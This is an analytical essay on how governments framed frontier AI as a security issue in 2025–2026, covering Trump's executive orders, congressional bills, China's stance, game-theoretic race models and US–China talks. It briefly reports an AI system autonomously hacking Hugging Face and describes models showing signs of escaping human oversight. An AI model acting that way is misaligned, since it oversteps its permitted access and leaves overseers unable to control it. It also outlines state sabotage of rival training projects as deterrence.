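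Britain's institute changed its name but kept much of its earlier work. It had tested models for cyber and biological risks from the start, and it still studies how to keep AI under human control. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The new name may have been partly intended to please the American government, since Vice-President JD Vance had told the Paris summit three days before the change that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

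Other governments were also losing interest in safety. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how international meetings turned to sovereignty, investment and adoption. Singer and colleagues point out that when France and India announced their own institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control.

Security is easier to fund partly because agencies with staff and budgets already work on it. The Biden administration asked Congress for about $13 billion for civilian agencies' cybersecurity in 2025. The year before, Congress had allowed up to $10 million to set up the AI safety institute. The two sums aren't directly comparable because the larger one covers every kind of computer system, but officials who want money for AI will still notice that security has the bigger budget.

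Security work also mainly benefits the country that funds it. Fixing software in American banks mainly protects Americans, but a reliable way to control AI would help every country, so each government has a reason to let others pay for it. Companies welcome help protecting their models from theft, whereas safety research might show that they should delay a product. Ministers who ignore a warning about foreign hackers also risk obvious blame. They had less reason to fear blame for ignoring warnings about AI acting against its developers' wishes, because there were few real incidents until 2026.

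### From Mythos to the June order

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The company said the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Anthropic limited the release to chosen partners, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software first. OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5-Cyber in a similar way. The two companies were therefore deciding which banks and software makers got a head start against hackers.

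Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that this suddenly changed the views of Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks. By early May they were considering federal reviews of advanced models before launch (Ticong, 2026, *Trump Eyes Federal Reviews for Advanced AI Models Before Launch*). The Commerce Department's center, which already had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, added new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that the government might approve AI models the way it approves medicines.

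The order that Trump declined to sign on 21 May was much milder. It already made testing voluntary and ruled out licensing. David Sacks, who had called Trump to argue against it, reportedly dismissed the draft as something "doomers wanted" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Its opponents may have expected voluntary tests to become compulsory in practice, or disliked the 90-day wait.

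Under the version that Trump signed on 2 June, the NSA uses a secret test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer that takes part gives officials access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Officials can also help choose those partners. The text puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse that coordinates fixes for software flaws.

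The order is about security in the strict sense, since it measures what a model could do to computers but not whether people could lose control of it. On the day of the signing, the White House said it was not overseeing all new models, because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

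### Oversight or acceleration?

Specialists immediately disagreed about how much had changed. Arnold & Porter, a law firm that advises companies, calls the order the administration's biggest step towards federal oversight of AI in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The firm notes that secret government review of frontier models survived the lobbying, and that the order does not specify what happens to a company that refuses to take part, which leaves agencies room to create incentives. Nitansha Bansal thinks the order could mark a formal change from innovation at all costs to innovation with caution, in the Atlantic Council collection *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues).

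CSIS reads the order as proof that "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, were still in charge. Five leading developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies. CSIS treats the cut from 90 days to 30 as a concession to industry. Officials may also lack the time and staff to do much in a month. Raul Brens writes in the Atlantic Council collection that the government needed roughly 60 days to respond to Mythos. The Tech Force, a programme the order uses to recruit cybersecurity specialists, had hired only ten employees, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*.

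On the text alone, CSIS had the better argument, but within a month the government was acting as if it had a licensing system. It issued its order to Anthropic over Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after the model's launch. On 26 June, according to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026), OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by the government. OpenAI added that this should not become the long-term default. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

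The order's ban on licensing did not prevent any of this because it says only that nothing in that section authorises a licensing requirement. It does not remove the government's powers under other laws, such as those on exports.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration issued the Fable order to punish Anthropic after their dispute over military use of Claude. That may have been one motive, but it cannot explain the limits on GPT-5.6. OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon when Anthropic would not, and it still had to accept government vetting of its first customers.

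By August the dispute was about whether to call the new system a voluntary framework or a licensing system. The administration finished the framework on 3 August and showed it to developers the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It does not plan to publish the framework. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The think tank leans Democratic, but its description fits the events of June well.

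Both early readings were therefore incomplete, because the administration did turn to oversight, but only of models it considered dangerous in the hands of an enemy. On 21 May Trump had refused to do anything that might reduce the American lead over China, but in June he accepted delays for two of the country's best models. The delays show that the administration could put security ahead of speed for a few weeks, but they were too short to show that it would do so for a year.

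### Loss of control reaches the White House

Several incidents over the summer made loss of control harder to ignore. In the best known, an OpenAI system acting autonomously hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On 16 September, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders about AI systems "escaping human oversight". The letter, published by ARI (2026), one of the groups, called for binding government standards, independent audits and protection for stronger state laws.

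Trump chose promises from AI companies instead. At the end of September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, xAI, signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They agreed to monitor their models' alignment and capabilities, keep models from hacking other systems and accept outside audits. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

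*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December each must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for those controls. The audits have no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor on time and still not have findings for years.

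The White House has accepted loss of control as a problem and given it to security officials. Unlike the June order, the commitments cover safety in the narrow sense. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that oversees the commitments. One of his deputies is Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic.

### Three proposals in Congress

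Congress could make such promises binding. Its first serious attempt in 2026 was the draft Great American AI Act. Bullock considered it the best federal plan yet for frontier AI safety, but harmful overall because it would override so many state laws. In July Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill. It would require independent audits and public reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

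By early December, three proposals were competing. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan, Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House |
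| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect make the administration's current approach official. That would matter because a company refused permission under a statute can usually read the rules and challenge the decision in court.

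The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with loss of control. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, since it might already be writing code for its successor at that stage. The regulator could also make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow and keep people involved in the research, which would let it stop fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models' unintended actions harmed others. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately.

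None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Trump opposes federal legislation on the subject, according to Duball, and Obernolte has not put his name to the revised FRONTIER Act. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help the bills get hearings, but overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Does Beijing fear losing control?

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of dangers and respond to emergencies. Most of the session was about making China self-reliant in chips and software.

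The Chinese Communist Party might take the risk of losing control of AI more seriously than most governments do. It has spent decades making sure that no company, army or church becomes a rival centre of power, and an AI system that people could not stop would be such a rival. But this habit of control could also make leaders overconfident, because they might assume that controlling a company means controlling its AI model.

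Some evidence suggests that China's concern about AI safety is real. Chinese scientists began discussing catastrophic risks in the late 2010s, well before the subject was useful in diplomacy. Andrew Yao, whose work Xi Jinping has praised in a public letter, told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". That July, the Communist Party's Central Committee set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety and listed it alongside measures on pandemics and cybersecurity. A national framework published in September 2025 includes loss of human control among the risks of AI.

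In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Chinese officials read Qiushi to learn what the leadership thinks, so the essay was written for them as well as for foreigners.

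There is also evidence that the language serves diplomacy. The Qiushi essay was about global AI governance, where Beijing wants to lead. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders call China's version of an AI safety institute, was launched at the Paris summit in February 2025. It is a network of universities and research bodies, centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its main job is to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews, found few signs that it would test models itself, unlike the British and American institutes. Some of its members do test models, including for whether they help users with dangerous chemicals, but the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

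Singer and colleagues conclude that many of the experts are sincere but that the government probably backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. Their proposed test was whether China's leaders would make concrete commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation but announced no compulsory domestic tests for catastrophic risk.

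In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, pledged through an industry alliance to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and study frontier risks. These pledges resemble those American companies made in 2026 and have the same weakness, since companies face no set penalty for breaking them.

China's priorities are clearer from what it requires of companies. A Chinese chatbot must pass a test on forbidden political answers before the public can use it, but no equivalent rule requires proof that people can keep the model under control. The government also encourages companies to release open-weight models, which nobody can recall if they prove dangerous. So the government's worry about losing control of AI is probably genuine, and may be growing, but it has not yet taken priority over growth or political control. The safety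 standards that China's planning agency promised in November could change this if they include compulsory tests for loss of control.

### What a security frame leaves out

The August framework covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the parameters, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It therefore does not cover Chinese open models. The framework also relies on companies wanting good relations with the US government, and a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that "China doesn't care about that". If open models keep trailing closed ones by about four months, reviewing an American model gives defenders roughly that long to prepare before anyone can download a similar one.

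Security officials also focus mainly on the moment when outsiders first get access to an AI system, but a system can escape control earlier, while only its developer is using it. Testing for hacking ability also doesn't help a patient whose hospital relies on a faulty diagnosis program. Steven Tiell, another contributor to the Atlantic Council collection, notes that the June order largely avoids the question of how federal agencies, including those that run health programmes, should use AI responsibly.

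The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects government networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so a model that is very good at hacking is both a danger and an opportunity. Jen Roberts, writing in the same collection, expects the secret tests to give the United States a significant intelligence advantage. The NSA may therefore be slow to ask a company to remove a dangerous ability that the agency benefits from.

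Secrecy makes such choices hard to check. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that treating frontier AI as a security matter takes decisions about access out of open politics. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it dislikes. Tech Policy Press proposes keeping the detailed tests secret but publishing a simple threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training, so developers would at least know whether the rules applied to them.

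Other governments don't know how the unpublished framework affects them either. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops American companies from sharing models with them. If it does, Britain's institute could lose early access to the models it was set up to test.

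## Does rivalry rule out coordination? The argument step by step

A government that treats AI safety as national security has reason to hide what it knows from its rivals, even though an AI system that escaped human control could harm every country involved. Many people in Washington go further and think rivalry rules out any agreement to be careful. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). On this view, China would overtake the United States if the United States slowed down, and Beijing must expect the United States to overtake China if China did.

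### The security dilemma

In 1903 a British army memo discussed whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, Britain would have spent a lot of money and be no better off. The memo favoured building. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

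A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. This can happen even if no state wants war. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and trade. American AI could alarm other countries in a similar way. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes the fear that the United States would use a large enough lead in AI to undermine another country's survival.

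Jervis compares two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. In a single round both therefore cheat, although both would be better off if neither did. In the stag hunt, hunters who work together catch a stag, which is everyone's first choice. But a hunter who expects the others to run off after rabbits should chase one too, so mistrust alone can make cooperation fail.

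Jervis argues that fear of being cheated is the main driver of the security dilemma, and that a state that could survive being cheated can wait and see. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States was far enough ahead to withstand a Soviet success. Supporters thought catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in 1955, so the United States led for about three years and gained no lasting dominance.

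The dilemma also depends on technology. It is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Missile submarines make it milder because they are hard to find and don't threaten one another, so one country can build more of them without forcing its rival to follow. AI is closer to the worst case. A model that finds software flaws can help its owner repair networks or break into them, and a rival cannot see from outside which the owner intends. It is less clear that AI favours attackers overall, because defenders can use a new model first, as Anthropic tried to arrange with Mythos.

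### How a race can erode safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this kind of worry into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The level of enmity between teams can also vary. At the maximum, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

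Suppose that enmity is at its maximum and that skill varies between 0 and 2. The model's formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

More rivals usually make a disaster more likely, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so gives up less by taking risks. But when teams know only their own skill, and skill matters far more than cutting corners, extra teams reduce the danger because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks to catch up. Less enmity always reduces the danger. In the two-team case, halving it cuts the 33% risk to 19% and the 42% risk to 23%.

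More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead. Taken literally, this would be an argument against letting Chinese and American inspectors into each other's data centres.

But the teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. In their model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival notices. They wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Their model seems closer to that rivalry, which has lasted years and in which each government reacts to the other's moves.

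### Why each side might have to race

Written out in full, the pessimistic argument is:

1. The first country to build far more capable AI will gain a decisive advantage.
2. Taking care slows a country down.
3. Rivals cannot check whether the other side is taking care.
4. Each country must therefore race, whatever the other does.

A decisive strategic advantage is the ability to get one's way in every area of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The best-known case for it is Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument about automated AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his prediction that the resulting military advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task, might overcome nuclear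 deterrence by locating an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by designing a missile defence that stopped any retaliation.

Worry about accidents can itself be a reason to want to win. Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make AI safe, while one level with its rival could not. This is probably the best case for winning first, because it is compatible with taking the danger seriously, but it depends on the leader slowing down when the time comes. *The three main doctrines* cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei for the idea that a temporary lead could become a durable one. In September 2026, he called for companies to slow frontier AI development so that safety research could catch up.

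There are good reasons to doubt that the advantage would be decisive. America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, as Graylin notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an article for the Asia Society. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Spies might also steal the winning model. Armed forces are slow to adopt new software, and Graylin writes that the American military can take over 12 months to certify a model for classified work.

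A supporter of racing can reply that a short lead is enough if the leader uses it quickly. But that would mean attacking a nuclear power with weapons never used in war, and the attacker would face retaliation if it missed even a few missiles. Leading in AI is likely to bring some military advantage, but a decisive one is only a possibility. That possibility may still do harm, because, as Rendall and colleagues warn, fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis even if the fear was unjustified.

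Taking care often slows a developer down, but not always. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which improves both safety and performance. A delay also matters less the further ahead the leader is. A 30-day government review, like the one in Trump's June order, uses up about a seventh of the seven-month lead that Epoch AI measured. If the lead is only two or three months, as Graylin estimates, the same review uses up a third to a half of it. These fractions overstate the setback, because developers can train their next model while they wait.

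### Could rivals check each other?

Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty to halt AI development would be "toothless" because neither side could verify that the other was obeying it. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They agree that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but argue that inspectors with physical access to data centres could often verify compliance without them.

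Training a frontier model takes many chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity and give off heat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how governments could combine several kinds of evidence. Infrared satellite images could help find a hidden data centre. Suppliers' records could show who had bought its specialised parts. Cameras inside declared centres could show whether anyone had removed or tampered with the chips, and whistleblowers could report what the cameras missed.

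This would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many small sites. Inspectors would then depend more on whistleblowers and on tracking each chip from factory to data centre. Chip tracking has a poor record so far, as the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China shows.

Counting chips also reveals only how much AI a country could train, not whether a company tested its model properly or stopped when the tests went badly. Checking that would mean looking at code and test results that companies and armies want to keep secret. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether the facility was following the rules. They call this speculative, and each side would first have to trust the inspector.

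The Cold War gives some reason to think rivals can coordinate. The Soviet Union's objections to inspections on its territory long held up arms control. In the early 1970s the superpowers settled for checking compliance with their own satellites, seismographs and spies, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). In 1988 they let each other's scientists measure nuclear explosions at their test sites. The paper recommends inspecting only the largest AI clusters and protecting trade secrets. Such an agreement could limit the size of training runs, but inspectors could not yet verify that developers were being careful.

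### A worked example

An invented example shows whether racing follows from these premises. Two states each choose to be careful or fast, and they divide AI benefits worth 100. Each gets 50 if they make the same choice, but if only one is fast, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The risk of disaster is 2% if both are careful, 12% if one is fast and 18% if both are. Each state loses L in a disaster, so its payoff is its share of the benefits minus the risk multiplied by L.

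| This state | Its rival | Share | Risk | Payoff if L = 200 | Payoff if L = 400 | Payoff if L = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50 | 2% | 46 | 42 | 38 |
| Fast | Careful | 80 | 12% | 56 | 32 | 8 |
| Careful | Fast | 20 | 12% | −4 | −28 | −52 |
| Fast | Fast | 50 | 18% | 14 | −22 | −58 |

If the rival is careful, care yields 50 − 0.02L and speed yields 80 − 0.12L. Care is better when 0.10L is more than 30, so L must be above 300. If the rival is fast, care yields 20 − 0.12L and speed yields 50 − 0.18L. Care is better only when 0.06L is more than 30, so L must be above 500.

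When L, the loss a disaster causes each state, is below 300, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If L is 200, both race and get 14 each, although they could have had 46 each by being careful. Between 300 and 500 they are in a stag hunt, in which each prefers to be careful if the other is. Above 500, each does better by being careful whatever its rival does. The pessimistic conclusion is therefore correct when L is 200 but wrong when L is 600, with everything else the same.

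Trust matters only when L is in the middle range, and even then a state doesn't need to be certain that its rival will be careful. If L is 400, care is the better choice as long as the state thinks the chance of its rival being careful is more than 37.5%. If L is 320, that chance needs to be more than about 84%. Imperfect inspections could therefore be good enough if both governments thought a disaster would be very damaging.

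National goals affect the split. A government that mainly wants its businesses to use AI loses little by coming second, while one that expects AI to decide wars could lose nearly everything. If only one state moves fast and it gets just 60 while its rival gets 40, being careful becomes the better response to a careful rival when L is above 100, and to a fast rival when L is above about 167. This is why evidence that China and the United States want different things from AI matters. If coming second does less harm than Washington thinks, agreement should be easier.

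Beliefs about danger affect L. Scientific warnings can raise it, and so could an accident that both governments see. A ruling party that feared losing power to machines would also have a high L. Disagreement between the two sides causes problems. If L is 600 for one state and 200 for the other, the worried state is careful and the other races. The racer gets 56 and the careful state gets −52.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches similar results with a more detailed model, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the harm from losing control is small compared with the prize, both states race. When the harm is large enough, both pause. In between, they may face a problem of trust, or the leader may pause while the state behind it races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a joint pause are limited today but improving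 as more people recognise the danger. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys in which experts disagreed widely.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that only racing is stable at low risk and only restraint at high risk, while either can last in between, so the pattern doesn't depend on the invented numbers. But all these models treat each side as a single player that understands the danger and carries out its decisions. A real president might promise caution in good faith and then fail to get his departments to carry it out, as Trump's repeated approval of action against chip smuggling suggests.

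### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects rivals to restrain each other by threats, as do his co-authors, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither side could start a nuclear war and survive it. If one country tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would have reason to stop it because it might succeed and dominate them, or lose control of its AI and endanger everyone.

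The threats would escalate in steps. A rival would start by spying on the project. It might then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on what each step means and to build large data centres far from cities. They also want governments to accept inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a chatbot.

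In the worked example, a believable threat of sabotage would make racing alone less attractive. If the threat reduced the lone racer's expected share from 80 to 60 and left its rival with 40, the thresholds would fall to 100 and 167. This would not require a treaty, which is a big advantage when neither government trusts the other. The threat could also give each side some leverage to demand inspections.

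Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see some promise in deterrence but doubt that it could stop AI progress permanently. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues use as a precedent, damaged Iranian centrifuges and delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn of escalation, because if developers learned to protect their projects from hackers, only the threat of missiles would be left.

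Deterrence is also harder when countries must keep their weapons secret. A country can show off a missile without making it useless, but if it reveals how it would break into a data centre, the owner will fix the flaw. Rivals would therefore have to believe in weapons they had never seen. They would also have to judge when a project had become dangerous enough to attack, although outsiders can hardly measure its progress, and a mistake could start a war.

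### Is the race mostly a story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if there was no real race, because it encourages people to cut corners and see rivals as enemies. In April 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors published a paper on technology companies as "power brokers" in the race between the United States and China.

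Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, argues that the AI race has no finish line. He says that rivals can copy any advance, that no company keeps the lead for long, and that China is concentrating on using AI throughout its economy while America pursues superintelligence. He adds that the loudest believers in a decisive advantage are AI companies and their investors, who want light regulation and government money. His warning is fair, but people who do business in both countries also have an interest in easing tensions.

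Graylin compares superintelligence to the stag in the stag hunt, with the United States hunting it alone. The comparison is weak because a lone hunter in that game always fails to catch the stag, whereas an American company might well build superintelligence without Chinese help.

The claim that the two countries are pursuing different things is stronger, and Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. But DeepSeek and Alibaba also have AGI ambitions, and their plans could change quickly if they had more chips. The idea of a race has also affected American policy. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. That recommendation gives Chinese officials good reason to prepare for a race, whether or not one existed before.

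The race is therefore partly a matter of perception, but governments that believe in it can make it real. In the worked example, both governments expect an 80–20 split because they believe the race is winner-takes-all. If the true split is nearer 60–40, better information about the rival's aims could make restraint possible without any change in the technology.

### What rivals can safely share

Rivals can still work together on parts of AI safety. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of a device that prevents unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons, as Bucknall and colleagues recount. From 2017 until at least 2022, Americans also co-authored AI safety research with Chinese researchers more often than with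 researchers from any other foreign country.

Bucknall and colleagues ask whether any joint project could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal other secrets, or give a partner a way to do harm. Of the four research areas they assess this way, they judge verification and shared protocols easier to cooperate on.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
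| Verification | Proving how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn secrets, or a partner hides a way to cheat | Easier |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries push standards that favour their own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | A partner uses it to build dangerous systems | Harder |
| Evaluations | Tests of hacking ability | Methods for bringing out a model's best performance also improve it | Harder |

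These judgements are about broad areas, and the risk can vary within each one. For example, testing whether a model makes biased statements is a form of evaluation, but it reveals little of military value. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws, to stop partners from building in a hidden way to cheat.

They leave open how much each kind of cooperation would help, and some safety research could encourage a race. Suppose both states in the worked example share a technique that halves every risk, to 1%, 6% and 9%. The thresholds then double, to 600 and 1,000. If L is 400, two states that trusted each other would have been careful without the technique, with a 2% risk of disaster. With it, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, and if both race the risk rises to 9%, even though the technique makes each choice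 safer.

Verification research avoids this drawback because it makes each side more confident in the other without making recklessness safer. Research that lets careful developers move faster should also help. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety favours restraint because firms can then advance without getting ahead of what is safe, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race.

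## What the United States and China have agreed since 2024

American and Chinese officials have held formal talks on AI since May 2024. So far they have agreed to keep talking, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by Washington's account, to keep people involved in military decisions. They have not agreed to slow AI development, to test any model or to let anyone inspect a data centre. If both governments feared an AI disaster enough, they should be willing to accept such limits.

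### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their technology companies. They issued no joint statement, set no date for a second round, and did not hold one before Biden left office.

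Biden and Xi made more progress on a narrower question when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States conceded nothing new, because it had already made the same commitment in its 2022 nuclear strategy. China had not said so publicly before, so it conceded slightly more.

Neither government promised to keep AI out of the systems that detect a missile attack or advise the leader who must respond. Under the Lima statement, a president with a few minutes to react to an AI system's false alarm would still count as "in control". Neither country can check the other's command system.

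### From Beijing to New York

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced two bodies for economic disputes, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. Talks on AI followed only in September and grew out of the trade negotiations.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Li called the talks "not bad", and Beijing's summary listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the proposal.

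Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, which were in their eighth round. Diplomats and White House security staff had led the earlier talks in Geneva. The change has a practical advantage because Bessent and He Lifeng already met regularly and had other reasons to keep meeting. Treasury also coordinates the repair of software flaws under Trump's June order, so it has some connection with AI security. But neither man directs his country's hacking operations or supervises its AI laboratories, and a tariff dispute could now interrupt the AI talks too.

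Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines were not part of the talks. Stanciuc notes that these controls are the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Leaving them out made the talks easier to start but removed the US concession most likely to persuade China to accept something difficult in return.

Less than two weeks earlier, Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). Robert Putnam's idea of two-level games helps explain the warning, since an official who wants a modest deal with a rival may need to sound tough at home first.

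### The Washington summit in two versions

Xi arrived in Washington three days later. On 24 September Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China held the same position (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi, however, urged safeguards during the visit, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

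The two governments published separate summaries after the summit. The American wording in the table comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes mostly from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a four-paragraph report by the state news agency.

| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
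| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November |
| Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |

The two versions are similar, and neither requires any action on a dangerous model. The most visible difference is in what they call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, but Xinhua continued to say AI. This could matter if officials ever have to decide whether to use the channel for an accident with an ordinary, fairly weak model.

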